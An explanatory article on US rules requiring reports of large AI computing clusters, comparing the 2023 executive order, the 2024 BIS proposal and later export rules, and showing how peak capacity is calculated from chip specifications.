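# US reporting rules for AI computing clusters: network-speed and capacity thresholds, and the gaps in them

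## What a cluster rule measures, and which rules are in force

A computing cluster is a set of machines on a network fast enough for them to work on one job together. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) train their largest models on such clusters, the biggest of which fill whole data centres with specialised chips. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required owners of very large clusters to report them to the US Commerce Department. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys of industry, proposed to make this requirement permanent. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no final version of the proposal appears to have been published. Since 19 November 2026 a different kind of rule has required exporters of advanced chips, and the overseas data centres that use them, to get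 a licence if large amounts of the computing power will go to companies from China and certain other countries.

### Why a large model needs a cluster

An AI model is, in practice, a long list of numbers called weights, which are set during training. The model makes predictions on a batch of data, software calculates how to change each weight to make the predictions a little better, and the process repeats with the next batch. Over many batches, this takes a very large number of arithmetic operations. The 2023 order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), set its threshold for models at 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 3,000 years to perform that many.

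So developers divide the work, commonly by giving each group of chips a copy of the model and a share of the batch. Each group computes corrections to the weights, and the next step begins only after all the groups have exchanged and averaged those corrections. Chips that finish early sit idle until the exchange is over. More chips on a slow network may therefore train a model no faster than fewer chips on a fast one, which is why cluster rules mention network speed.

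*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses "cluster" for any amount of computing hardware that works as a single system, even when its parts are far apart. It adds that AI clusters typically occupy large data centres, because communication over distance is inefficient. The 2023 order covered only this typical case, defining a cluster as machines inside one data centre. Several of the gaps in the rules involve hardware that fits the paper's definition but not the order's.

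The case for asking about hardware starts from how hard everything else is to watch. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share, Sastry and colleagues argue, whereas large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws a great deal of electricity, and computing power is easy to measure and verify. The hardware also comes first. A company has to assemble the cluster before the training run begins, so a report at that stage reaches officials while there is no model to steal or misuse, and while they can still ask what the owner intends. (The order and the proposal also covered planned training runs, but a plan is easier to revise than a building.)

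BIS gave a more specific reason in its Federal Register proposal (2024). It wanted to know how many US companies were developing "dual-use foundation models", planned to, or had the hardware to do so. The term means broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of weights that could perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon. The bureau argued that this information would let the government decide whether to stimulate the development of such models for the defence industry, and prepare for their use by adversaries. BIS probably emphasised defence partly because it relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the President demand information to assess whether American industry can support the national defence. A pure safety argument would have fitted that purpose poorly.

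A cluster report gives the location and capacity of the machines but not their use, which is a weakness because the same hardware can train a new model one month and run an old one for paying customers the next. Sastry and colleagues also concede that some narrow models may have dangerous capabilities but need little computing power, so no threshold for large clusters would catch them. They warn that this kind of oversight can expose commercial secrets, and they would exempt small-scale computing altogether. The American thresholds fitted that advice on exemptions, since BIS estimated in 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded them.

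### Operations, rates and totals

An operation is one arithmetic step. The 2023 order counted both integer operations (steps on whole numbers) and floating-point operations (steps on numbers with a decimal point). AI chips mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. The 2024 proposal followed industry convention and counted each such calculation, for example 2 × 3 + 4, as two operations.

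A cluster's peak capacity is the most operations per second that all its chips together could perform in theory. A toy cluster of ten chips, each able to perform 1,000 operations per second, has a peak capacity of 10,000 operations per second. Peak capacity is a rate, whereas training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. If a model takes 36 million operations to train, the toy cluster needs at least an hour (3,600 seconds at 10,000 operations per second).

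The 2023 order set one threshold for models, 10²⁶ operations, and one for clusters, 10²⁰ operations per second. The two numbers are easy to confuse because they look similar, but they differ in unit as well as size. A cluster exactly at its threshold, running at peak, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model that reaches the 10²⁶ threshold.

Real clusters run below their peak because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and because machines fail. If the toy cluster averages 4,000 operations per second during training, its utilisation is 40 per cent, and the one-hour job takes two and a half hours. Estimates of training compute based on hours of chip time depend heavily on utilisation, but the cluster threshold does not, because both the order and the proposal refer to the theoretical maximum. Switching the machines off for half the year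 does not change a cluster's peak capacity.

Precision is the number of bits (zeros and ones) that a chip uses for each number. Eight bits can represent 256 different values, and 16 bits can represent 65,536. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory, so many AI chips perform about twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16. Measured at 8 bits instead of 16, the toy cluster's peak would rise from 10,000 to 20,000 with the same hardware. Neither the order nor the proposal specified a precision for the 10²⁰ figure, so there is real room to dispute which clusters reach it.

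Network speed is measured in gigabits per second (Gbit/s), or billions of bits per second. A byte is eight bits, so a 100 Gbit/s link carries 12.5 gigabytes per second. A model with ten billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 20 gigabytes. Copying it takes 1.6 seconds at 100 Gbit/s and 160 seconds at 1 Gbit/s, the speed of a good home connection. Training would be very slow if every step ended with a 160-second wait. The order set its threshold at 100 Gbit/s, and the proposal set its threshold at 300 Gbit/s.

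### Two kinds of trigger, two kinds of duty

A cluster-level trigger applies a rule based on the size or networking of hardware, while a model-level trigger applies one based on the compute used to train a model. The 2023 order and the 2024 proposal contained both, and either was enough to require a report. A cloud company that rented out all of a large enough cluster would have had to report it even if the company never trained a model. A developer that owned no chips would have had to report a large enough dual-use model that it trained on rented machines. A developer could also cross the model threshold on hardware well below the cluster threshold. A cluster a tenth of the threshold size would take about four months at peak speed.

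Rules also differ in what happens after someone crosses a threshold. Under a reporting duty, the owner can go ahead but must tell the government. The 2024 proposal would have let BIS ask follow-up questions, but gave it no power to stop a project. If a rule requires a licence, the transaction is unlawful until BIS approves it, and BIS may refuse.

The reporting duties and export licences also differ in their legal basis, and so in where they apply. The reporting duties rested on the Defense Production Act and covered clusters in the United States. Export licences rest on the Export Administration Regulations, which govern goods and technology that leave the United States or change hands abroad. A licensing regime can therefore be very strict about chips in Malaysia and provide no information about a cluster in Texas.

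Some licensing rules do include reporting, as a condition of lighter treatment. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025 to control the worldwide spread of advanced chips, capped the chips that most countries could receive. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that providers there could get higher caps if they met security standards and accepted strict reporting. The November 2026 rule has a similar provision. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, but companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if they meet certain reporting conditions.

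### Where the four measures stand in December 2026

In the table, "restricted countries" means Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5. That group is the export regulations' list of countries under a US arms embargo, and it includes China.

| Measure | What it measured | Whom it bound | Duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | Clusters: machines in one data centre, network over 100 Gbit/s, peak capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. Models: training compute over 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for mainly biological sequence data | Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster; companies developing such models | Report | Not in force since January 2025 |
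| BIS proposed rule, September 2024 | Clusters: network over 300 Gbit/s, peak capacity over 10²⁰ operations per second. Models: training runs over 10²⁶ operations | Nobody yet; it would have bound US citizens, permanent residents and organisations, and anyone located in the US | Report | Never in force; no final rule or withdrawal notice found |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Advanced chips by country of destination; training compute of models whose weights went abroad | Exporters and re-exporters | Licence | Not in force; BIS never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026 |
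| BIS interim final rule, November 2026 | Volume of computing power that overseas data centres supply to companies from restricted countries; separately, chips by country of destination | Chip exporters; owners and operators of overseas data centres | Licence, with reporting as a condition of one exemption | In force since 19 November 2026 |

An interim final rule takes effect before the public comment period, which is 60 days in this case, so BIS may still amend the November text. The text uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" because a recent executive order required the change.

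The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Two days before that deadline, Commerce announced the rule's rescission in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* records that the head of the bureau told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. Despite the announcement, the rule stayed on the books for another eighteen months, until the November rule formally rescinded it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision from May 2026, addressed the announcement's legal standing.

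The status of the 2024 proposal is less clear. A proposed rule binds nobody until the agency publishes a final version, and neither a final version nor a notice of withdrawal has turned up. In September 2025, eight months after the order behind the proposal was revoked, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reproduced a Commerce agenda that still listed the proposal among rules at the final stage. The proposal is also missing from the withdrawn trade rules in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*. This is fairly weak evidence that BIS still intends to finish the rule, since an agency can leave an entry in its agenda without working on it.

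The docket does not settle the proposal's current status either. In a copy from February 2026, FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231* lists only the proposal. But a final version would probably have its own docket, because that number encodes a date, 5 September 2024, and the November 2026 rule's number follows the same pattern. The identifier for the whole rulemaking, RIN 0694-AJ55, is better to follow. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026) reports that a newer agenda came out in early July 2026, with separate lists for active, completed and long-term actions. Anyone who needs the proposal's current status should look for the RIN there.

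Reviving the proposal would take some redrafting because BIS cited the 2023 order, which is no longer in force, as one of its legal authorities. BIS also cited the Defense Production Act, whose information-gathering power does not depend on the order. This administration or a later one could therefore require cluster reports without a new statute, as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

As of December 2026, no federal measure adopted since October 2026 is known to require owners of clusters inside the United States to report them. This finding is provisional because the Federal Register for those months has not been searched systematically. The November rule does not require domestic reporting. BIS summarises it as a control on overseas data centres, a licence requirement for five more countries, tighter presumptions for chip manufacturers and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. The closest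 the rule comes to a cluster report is the paperwork that lets an American company ship chips to those five countries without a licence, and that concerns hardware abroad.

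## Who had to report, what and when: the 2023 order and the 2024 proposal

The 2023 order and the 2024 proposal are the closest the federal government has come to a standing requirement to report large clusters inside the United States. The order placed no duty on cluster owners directly. Instead, section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster". The reports had to give each cluster's location and total computing power. Section 4.2(b) also required the Secretary to define such clusters, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to keep the definition up to date. The order's figures of 100 Gbit/s and 10²⁰ operations per second were to apply until Commerce produced its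 own.

### The two definitions, clause by clause

BIS proposed its replacement in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). In both the 2023 order and the proposal, "transitively connected" means roughly that machines are linked through a chain of connections, even if no cable runs directly between them.

| Element | Order, October 2023 | Proposal, September 2024 | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
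| Site | Machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" | No condition | Wider |
| Network | "Transitively connected" by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s | Same wording, but greater than 300 Gbit/s | Narrower |
| Peak capacity | 10²⁰ operations per second | Greater than 10²⁰ operations per second | Almost none |
| Sparsity | No mention | "Without sparsity" | Narrower, if the order allowed the higher figure |
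| Multiply-and-add | No mention | Counts as two operations | Wider, if the order allowed counting it as one |
| Precision | No mention | No mention | None |
| Event | Acquiring, developing or possessing | Acquiring, developing or coming into possession | Possibly narrower |

BIS explained only one of these changes, saying that it counted a multiply-and-add as two operations because that was the industry convention. It called the new figures "updated" parameters and invited comments on them. Elsewhere in the proposal, it said it expected to revise the technical conditions as technology advanced. BIS therefore most likely raised the threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s because data centre networks had become faster and the old figure covered more ordinary facilities than it wanted. This is an inference that BIS never confirmed.

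The exclusion of sparsity is easier to explain. Sparsity is a chip feature that skips zeros and can double a chip's advertised peak rate. Suppose a cluster's chips total 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second with sparsity and 0.6 × 10²⁰ without it. The proposal would not have required the owner to report the cluster, whereas under the order the requirement depended on which figure counted as the theoretical maximum.

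BIS did not explain why it removed the site condition, the change that most needs an explanation. For example, a company might fill two neighbouring buildings with machines, each building having a peak capacity of 0.6 × 10²⁰, and join them with a fast network. If each building was a data centre in its own right, neither would have met the order's definition, but together they would have met the proposal's, as long as the link between them counted as data center networking of over 300 Gbit/s. BIS may have had such campuses in mind, but it kept the phrase "data center networking", which an owner could have argued still meant the network inside a single data centre.

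By contrast, a large cluster in one building on a 200 Gbit/s network would have met the order's definition but not the proposal's. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024), described the proposal's cluster threshold as higher than the order's. That is true of the network speed, but it leaves out the proposal's wider site condition, which kept the proposal from being simply a looser version of the order.

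### Who would have reported, and on what occasion

Section 4.2(a) set no nationality limit. The BIS proposal would have applied to "covered U.S. persons", which included US citizens, lawful permanent residents, individuals located in the United States, and organisations that exist under US law, including their foreign branches. Both universities and companies would have counted.

The duty therefore depended on who held the cluster, and could have reached some clusters abroad. An American company that held a cluster in Ireland directly or through a branch would have had to report it. The law firm Steptoe (2024) noticed that BIS mentioned branches but not subsidiaries, and inferred that subsidiaries would fall outside the rule. If so, the proposal's foreign reach was probably quite small, since companies commonly hold overseas property through local subsidiaries.

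A similar problem arises with foreign companies in the United States. BIS's definition includes "any person (individual) located in the United States", which seems to limit that part of the definition to human beings, although Steptoe summarises it as including entities located in the country. If so, a foreign company that directly owned a cluster in Texas would not have had to report it, but the American subsidiary that such a company would normally set up would have had to.

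BIS did not define "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession". On an ordinary reading, a company acquires a cluster by buying it, and develops one by building it or by expanding a smaller cluster past the threshold. Coming into possession would cover a cluster gained through a merger. Leases are harder to classify. A developer that rents every machine in a cluster for two years has arguably come into possession of it, while the cloud company that built the cluster has clearly developed it, so both might have had to report it.

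The change from "possess" to "coming into possession" creates another difficulty, because the new phrase describes an event. A company that already held a large cluster when the rule took effect, and added nothing to it, would arguably have had no activity to report. BIS almost certainly did not intend this. In the introduction to the proposal, it described the duty as applying to those who "acquire, develop, or possess" clusters, and it wrote that companies which had already developed them would have to submit information each quarter. But the introduction is not part of the rule itself, so an owner who wanted to avoid reporting could have pointed to the narrower wording. BIS would have needed to fix the wording in a final version.

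### Notices, questions and penalties

A covered person would have begun by emailing BIS a notice each quarter, on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October. Each notice would have covered activities planned for the next six months, so the 15 April notice would have included plans up to 15 October. Because these periods overlap, a project planned well in advance would have appeared in two notices before it was complete.

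BIS would have had no warning of faster deals. A company that decided on 20 April to buy an existing cluster and took possession on 10 July would have completed the purchase before its next notification date, 15 July. It might not have had to report the purchase even then, because the regulatory paragraph on timing refers only to planned activities. However, BIS's introduction also refers to activities during the past quarter, and Steptoe reads the duty as covering both.

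BIS prescribed no form for the notice. Steptoe thought it could be fairly general, while another law firm, Skadden (2024), expected it to include the location of the planned activities. BIS would then have sent questions asking for more detail, and the recipient would have had 30 calendar days to answer them. If BIS found the answers incomplete, the recipient would have had 14 days to revise them. The recipient would have had seven days to answer any clarifying questions, but could have asked for longer.

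Answering BIS's questions could have taken most of a quarter. If BIS sent them on 1 May, a company's answers would have been due by 31 May. If BIS then asked the company on 10 June to complete its answers, the company would have had until 24 June. The answer to a clarifying question sent on 1 July would have been due by 8 July, a week before the next notice. BIS set no deadline for sending its questions.

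The questions had to address four topics, all concerning models: training activities and their security, ownership and protection of model weights, the results of red-team tests (deliberate attempts to find dangerous or faulty behaviour), and other information about safety or national security. The topics did not include the location or capacity of clusters, which the order had expressly required companies to report. BIS could ask about other things, and Orrick's *Proposed AI Reporting Requirements Tracking the Development of Foundational AI Models* (2024) listed the acquisition, location and total computing power of clusters among the information that companies would have to disclose, which was a reasonable expectation given the order's wording. Still, a cloud company that owned a large cluster but trained no models of its own could have learned very little from the proposed regulation about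 what its report would contain.

After sending a notice, a company with no new activity would have had to confirm this on each of the next seven quarterly dates. For example, a company whose only notice was dated 15 April 2025 would have sent confirmations from 15 July 2025 until 15 January 2027, and could then have stopped until it had something new to report. On the narrow reading of "coming into possession", that company might still have been running the cluster at full capacity when its reports ended.

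The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed adding the new reporting duty to Part 702 of the Commerce Department's regulations, which governs BIS's industry surveys and sets the penalties for not answering them. According to the text on BIS's website, BIS can subpoena anyone who fails to answer a survey, and the government can ask a federal court to compel an answer. Wilful failure is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is tiny compared with the cost of a large cluster, so the court order and the risk of prison would have mattered more.

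Mayer Brown concluded that these penalties would cover the new reports. That seems right for a company that ignored BIS's questions, but it is less clear for a company that never sent a notice, because the existing penalties apply to people who have received a survey or another request for information. BIS did not propose to change that wording. Prosecutors might have relied on the Defense Production Act, from which Part 702 takes its criminal penalty.

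Under the existing rules in Part 702, a private non-disclosure agreement does not excuse anyone from answering, so a cloud company could not have refused to discuss a cluster because of its contract with a customer. The rules also allow BIS to exempt a respondent that has been in business for less than a year. A company that set up a new entity to own each data centre might have tried to use this exemption, although BIS would not have had to grant it.

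BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies in total would meet the model or cluster thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents but did not convert this into dollars. Split among 15 companies, the burden would be about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time per year.

### The survey of early 2024

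The range of zero to 15 is odd because BIS had already sent a mandatory survey to leading companies that it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. It issued the survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline. Three days later, the White House announced that Commerce was using the Defense Production Act to make such companies report safety test results and other information. According to the fact sheet archived by the American Presidency Project, they also had to report large computing clusters. The announcement did not make clear how Commerce had imposed these duties. When BIS described the survey in its proposal that September, Mayer Brown concluded that the White House had probably been referring to that survey.

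Neither BIS nor *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024), a post on the law firm Covington's blog Inside Government Contracts, lists companies that owned clusters but developed no models among the survey's recipients. The order left it to the Secretary of Commerce to require reports, and the survey is the only requirement Commerce is known to have imposed under section 4.2(a). A cloud company that received no survey therefore probably had no enforceable duty to report its cluster in 2024. If so, the order's definition of a cluster may never have bound anyone except a small group of model developers.

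BIS does not appear to have published any results, including how many companies replied or how many clusters they reported. Part 702 makes all survey answers confidential unless the head of BIS determines that withholding them would be contrary to the interest of the national defence. An official who wilfully discloses them without that determination faces the same maximum penalty as a company that wilfully refuses to answer. These rules explain why BIS has not published company names and locations, but perhaps not why it has withheld totals.

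The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), that the proposal followed a "pilot survey". In a separate sentence, it wrote that the information from the new reports would be vital. This second statement is the bureau's argument for its own rule, and the release does not present it as a finding of the survey. FedScoop's *Commerce proposes new requirements for AI developers, cloud providers*, which drew on the release, nevertheless reported that the survey had found the information in the proposed reports to be "vital" for safety and reliability.

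The estimate of zero to 15 companies may be the only published evidence of what BIS learned. BIS may have known the exact number and given a range to protect confidentiality. Or it may not have known, because it had asked developers about their models but had never systematically asked hardware owners.

Under the proposal, companies that had already completed the BIS survey would have reported only additions and changes to their answers.

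### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

BIS relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute known mainly for letting the president increase the production of goods for national defence and give government orders priority. Section 705 lets the president demand information for industry studies, and require reports and inspect records as necessary to administer the Act. The president had delegated this authority to Commerce in an earlier order, Executive Order 13603, and Commerce had passed it on to BIS.

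The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued after the 2024 election that President Biden had stretched the Act beyond its text and historical purposes. It objected that the order gathered information and required disclosures, whereas the Act had traditionally served to boost production, build stockpiles or prioritise purchases of tangible goods.

This is not very convincing as an argument about the text. Section 705 is about information, and it names industry studies as a permitted use. Such studies also predate the AI order. BIS set out its procedures for them in a 2015 regulation, *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950*, and Steptoe cites a recent survey of the semiconductor industry as an example. A government that wants to increase production needs to know what industry can already produce, and a survey is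 the obvious way to find out.

The objection is stronger against some of the information BIS wanted to collect, such as whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, which looks like a question for a safety regulator. BIS justified such questions by citing the need to prepare for hostile use of dangerous models. That reasoning is coherent, but it could justify collecting almost any information about an important technology. A quarterly reporting duty with no end date also differs from an occasional study of an industry, although section 705 does mention requiring reports.

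Cluster reports fit the Act best of anything in the scheme, because the number, location and capacity of AI clusters are facts about industrial capacity, much like the number and output of shipyards. A critic of the red-team questions could accept the cluster reports without contradiction.

Critics may have worried more about what would follow the reports. BIS could not have ordered safety measures, but Steptoe thought companies might review their procedures once BIS asked about them, because the answers could affect later policy. Mayer Brown expected BIS to learn from the reports where further licensing controls might be warranted. No court seems to have ruled on whether the Act authorized the AI reporting requirements, and there was little reason to seek a ruling after the order was revoked.

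### Public comments on the proposal

BIS accepted comments until 11 October 2024, and asked in particular about the quarterly schedule, the collection and storage of sensitive information, and the thresholds. In *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, called the reports a good first step. It argued, however, that a quarterly snapshot would have limited use without more context, because companies have different safety and security protocols, which affect how officials should interpret their plans. Answers to BIS's questions about security and red-team tests would have provided some of this context for companies that trained models.

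The institute's argument is about the content of the reports. Industry's view of the 300 Gbit/s and 10²⁰ figures is harder to establish. BIS has issued no official summary of objections to them, because an agency normally responds to the main comments in a final rule, and none has appeared. The individual comments are filed under docket BIS-2024-0047 on the federal rulemaking portal.

### The revocation, and what survived it

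President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The revocation is item (ggg) of Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Some accounts date it to 23 January and attribute it to Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

Order 14148 revoked Biden's Order 14110, but the revocation is easily attributed to Order 14179 by mistake. The opening section of Order 14179 includes the statement that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". Trump repeated the attribution in a December 2025 order on state AI laws (Federal Register, 2025), writing that he had revoked his predecessor's policy pursuant to Order 14179. But section 5 of Order 14179 refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", so the revocation had already taken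 place. The publication dates add to the confusion, since Order 14148 appeared in the Federal Register on 28 January and Order 14179 on 31 January.

Revoking the order did not automatically withdraw the proposal. In Order 14148, Trump told the directors of his domestic and economic policy councils to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders. In Order 14179, he told his advisers on science, AI and national security to do a similar review for the AI order alone, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The BIS proposal was an obvious candidate for such action, and it had not become part of the regulations by 20 July 2026. On that date, *Title 15* of the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, showed Part 702 ending at section 702.6. The proposal would have added the cluster duty as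 section 702.7.

Trump's December 2025 order includes a plan for federal reporting on AI models, but not on clusters. He told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state laws. He also asked his advisers to draft legislation overriding state AI laws, but said it should not override lawful state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from general permitting reforms. A state might therefore have some room to require cluster reports, although the task force the order created to challenge state AI laws could still take it to court.

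BIS could also still send cluster owners another mandatory survey under the existing Part 702, without writing a new rule. The survey would have to serve a study of the industrial base and not duplicate data BIS already had. Only companies that received it would have to answer, so BIS would first need to find out who owned the clusters.

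## Calculating a cluster's peak capacity

The order and the proposal both set a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, but neither explained how to calculate a cluster's total. The calculation requires only a list of the chips and the manufacturers' data sheets, but manufacturers advertise several speeds for each chip, and neither definition made clear which one counts. Depending on the speed used, a cluster would need about 25,000 or about 101,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to reach the threshold.

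### From a list of chips to a total

The calculation has five steps:

1. List the AI chips in the cluster by exact model. Nvidia rates the H100 for its large servers at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but rates the version on a plug-in card at only about 756 trillion.
2. Choose the precision. Sixteen bits is the usual choice for comparing AI clusters.
3. Take the manufacturer's rate at that precision, without sparsity. Nvidia's headline 16-bit figure for the H100 is 1,979 trillion, and a footnote explains that this includes sparsity. The figure without it is half as large.
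4. Check that the rate counts a multiply-and-add as two operations. Chip makers normally count this way, so the figure seldom needs changing.
5. Multiply each model's rate by the number of chips of that model, and add up the results.

An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 101,000 chips. At 8 bits, each chip performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second, and about 50,500 chips are enough. Counting sparsity doubles the rate again and lowers the number to about 25,000. The chip uses largely the same circuits for all precisions, so an owner should not add the 8-bit rate to the 16-bit one.

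Researchers who track AI hardware use much the same method. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) measured the performance of about 500 systems by adding up the advertised maximum speeds of each system's chips, without sparsity. The largest in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, probably 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same rated speed. For Colossus, the five steps give 1.98 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 16 bits, in line with the paper's figure of 2.0 × 10²⁰.

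Newer chips also offer 4-bit arithmetic, which widens the range of possible figures for a cluster's peak capacity. Nvidia's specifications for a rack of 72 B300 chips give about 1.08 × 10¹⁸ 4-bit operations per second without sparsity, or 15,000 trillion per chip. The 8-bit rate is about 5,000 trillion per chip. This 8-bit rate agrees with *AI data centers updates*, a changelog from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. The changelog lists 58,300 B300s at a Meta site in Aiken as equivalent to 147,000 H100s at 8 bits.

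| What is counted | H100: trillion operations per second | H100s needed for 10²⁰ | B300: trillion operations per second | B300s needed for 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 990 | 101,000 | 2,500 | 40,000 |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 1,980 | 50,500 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,960 | 25,300 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 4-bit, without sparsity | Not offered | – | 15,000 | 6,700 |
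| 4-bit, with sparsity | Not offered | – | 20,000 | 5,000 |

Many owners add new chips to old ones. A cluster of 60,000 H100s can perform 0.59 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 16 bits, well below the threshold of 10²⁰. Adding 20,000 B300s contributes another 0.5 × 10²⁰ and takes the total over the threshold. The owner must use the same precision for both groups of chips. Taking each chip's fastest rate would add 8-bit operations on the H100s to 4-bit operations on the B300s, and the sum would not measure anything the cluster could do on one job.

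### What the two definitions left open

The 2023 order, as published on GovInfo, gives the capacity threshold in "integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI" but doesn't specify how many bits each operation uses. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics pointed this out the week President Biden signed the order. It listed 64, 32, 16 and 8 bits as possibilities and said 16 was the most likely, because AI companies usually report performance at that precision.

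The 64-bit reading is the easiest to reject. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, but AI training does not. An H100 performs only about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so an owner would have needed about 1.5 million of them to reach the threshold.

Choosing between 16 and 8 bits is harder. The order referred to a "theoretical maximum", and a chip's maximum is its rate at the lowest precision it supports. On its own, that phrase would support using the 8-bit rate for the H100 and the 4-bit rate for the B300. But the order also limited the measure to capacity "for training AI", which suggests excluding any precision that developers do not use for training.

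That qualification makes the threshold depend on industry practice. According to Pilz and colleagues, AI training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers in the late 2010s, and by 2025 seemed to be moving to 8-bit. They add that developers usually do not report which precision they use, so it is hard to tell when a format became common. A cluster of 60,000 H100s is below the threshold at 16 bits and above it at 8 bits. On this reading, its owner could have become subject to the reporting rule without changing the cluster, because other companies had changed how they trained their models.

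Pilz and colleagues used both approaches. They reported trends at 16 bits, partly because the highest available rate would have exaggerated the power of early-2020s systems whose 8-bit circuits developers rarely used for training. But they used the highest rate at 32, 16 or 8 bits to decide which systems were large enough for the dataset. Tracking trends requires a consistent measure, but there is more reason to use a system's maximum rate when judging its size. A reporting threshold is a test of size, so the second approach is probably the better guide for a regulator.

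It is less clear whether 4-bit arithmetic counts toward a cluster's capacity. Chip makers promote it mainly for running finished models, so the owner of 7,000 B300s could reasonably have argued that the chips' 4-bit speed was not capacity for training. That argument weakens as developers learn to train at 4 bits, which some had begun to try by 2025.

BIS resolved two of the uncertainties in its 2024 proposal. It excluded sparsity. This was sensible because the H100 doubles its rate only when at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero, a pattern developers have to impose on a model. BIS also told owners to count a multiply-and-add as two operations. Counting it as one would have halved every chip's rate and raised the threshold to about 202,000 H100s at 16 bits.

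The proposal did not specify a numerical precision. In the Federal Register, BIS kept the phrase "integer or floating-point operations" and changed "for training AI" to "for AI training", which means the same. BIS did not raise bit length in its request for comments. The number of chips needed to reach the threshold therefore still depended on the precision chosen, although the proposal narrowed the range from 25,000–101,000 to 50,500–101,000 for the H100, and from 5,000–40,000 to 6,700–40,000 for the B300.

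If the proposal had become final in this form, a cautious owner would have calculated the cluster's peak capacity at the lowest precision in use for training and reported if the result passed 10²⁰. An unnecessary notice would have meant sending an email and answering some follow-up questions.

### Total processing performance

Export controls already had a measure that deals with precision much better. Total processing performance (TPP) rates a chip by its speed multiplied by the length of the numbers:

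TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-adds per second) × (bits per number)

The formula includes the 2 because a multiply-and-add counts as two operations, so the product of the first two terms is normally the rate on the data sheet. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives 990 × 16 = 15,840. Halving the length of the numbers to 8 bits doubles the speed to 1,980 trillion, so the result is the same, 1,980 × 8 = 15,840.

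The product of speed and bit length is the same at every precision only if the chip maker designs the chip that way. The B300 has a TPP of 40,000 at both 16 bits (2,500 × 16) and 8 bits (5,000 × 8). But Nvidia gave it extra 4-bit capability, so its 4-bit speed is three times its 8-bit speed, not twice, and its TPP at 4 bits is 60,000 (15,000 × 4). At the other extreme, the H100's TPP at 64 bits is only about 4,300. The export regulations use the highest TPP that a chip achieves at any precision, without sparsity, so the B300's rating is 60,000 and its owner cannot choose a lower figure.

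A cluster's aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all its chips. The order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second is 100 million trillion operations per second, which at 16 bits is 1.6 billion TPP (100 million × 16). This is equivalent to about 101,000 H100s or 26,700 B300s. The November 2026 rule has a threshold of 12 million TPP, less than a hundredth of the order's.

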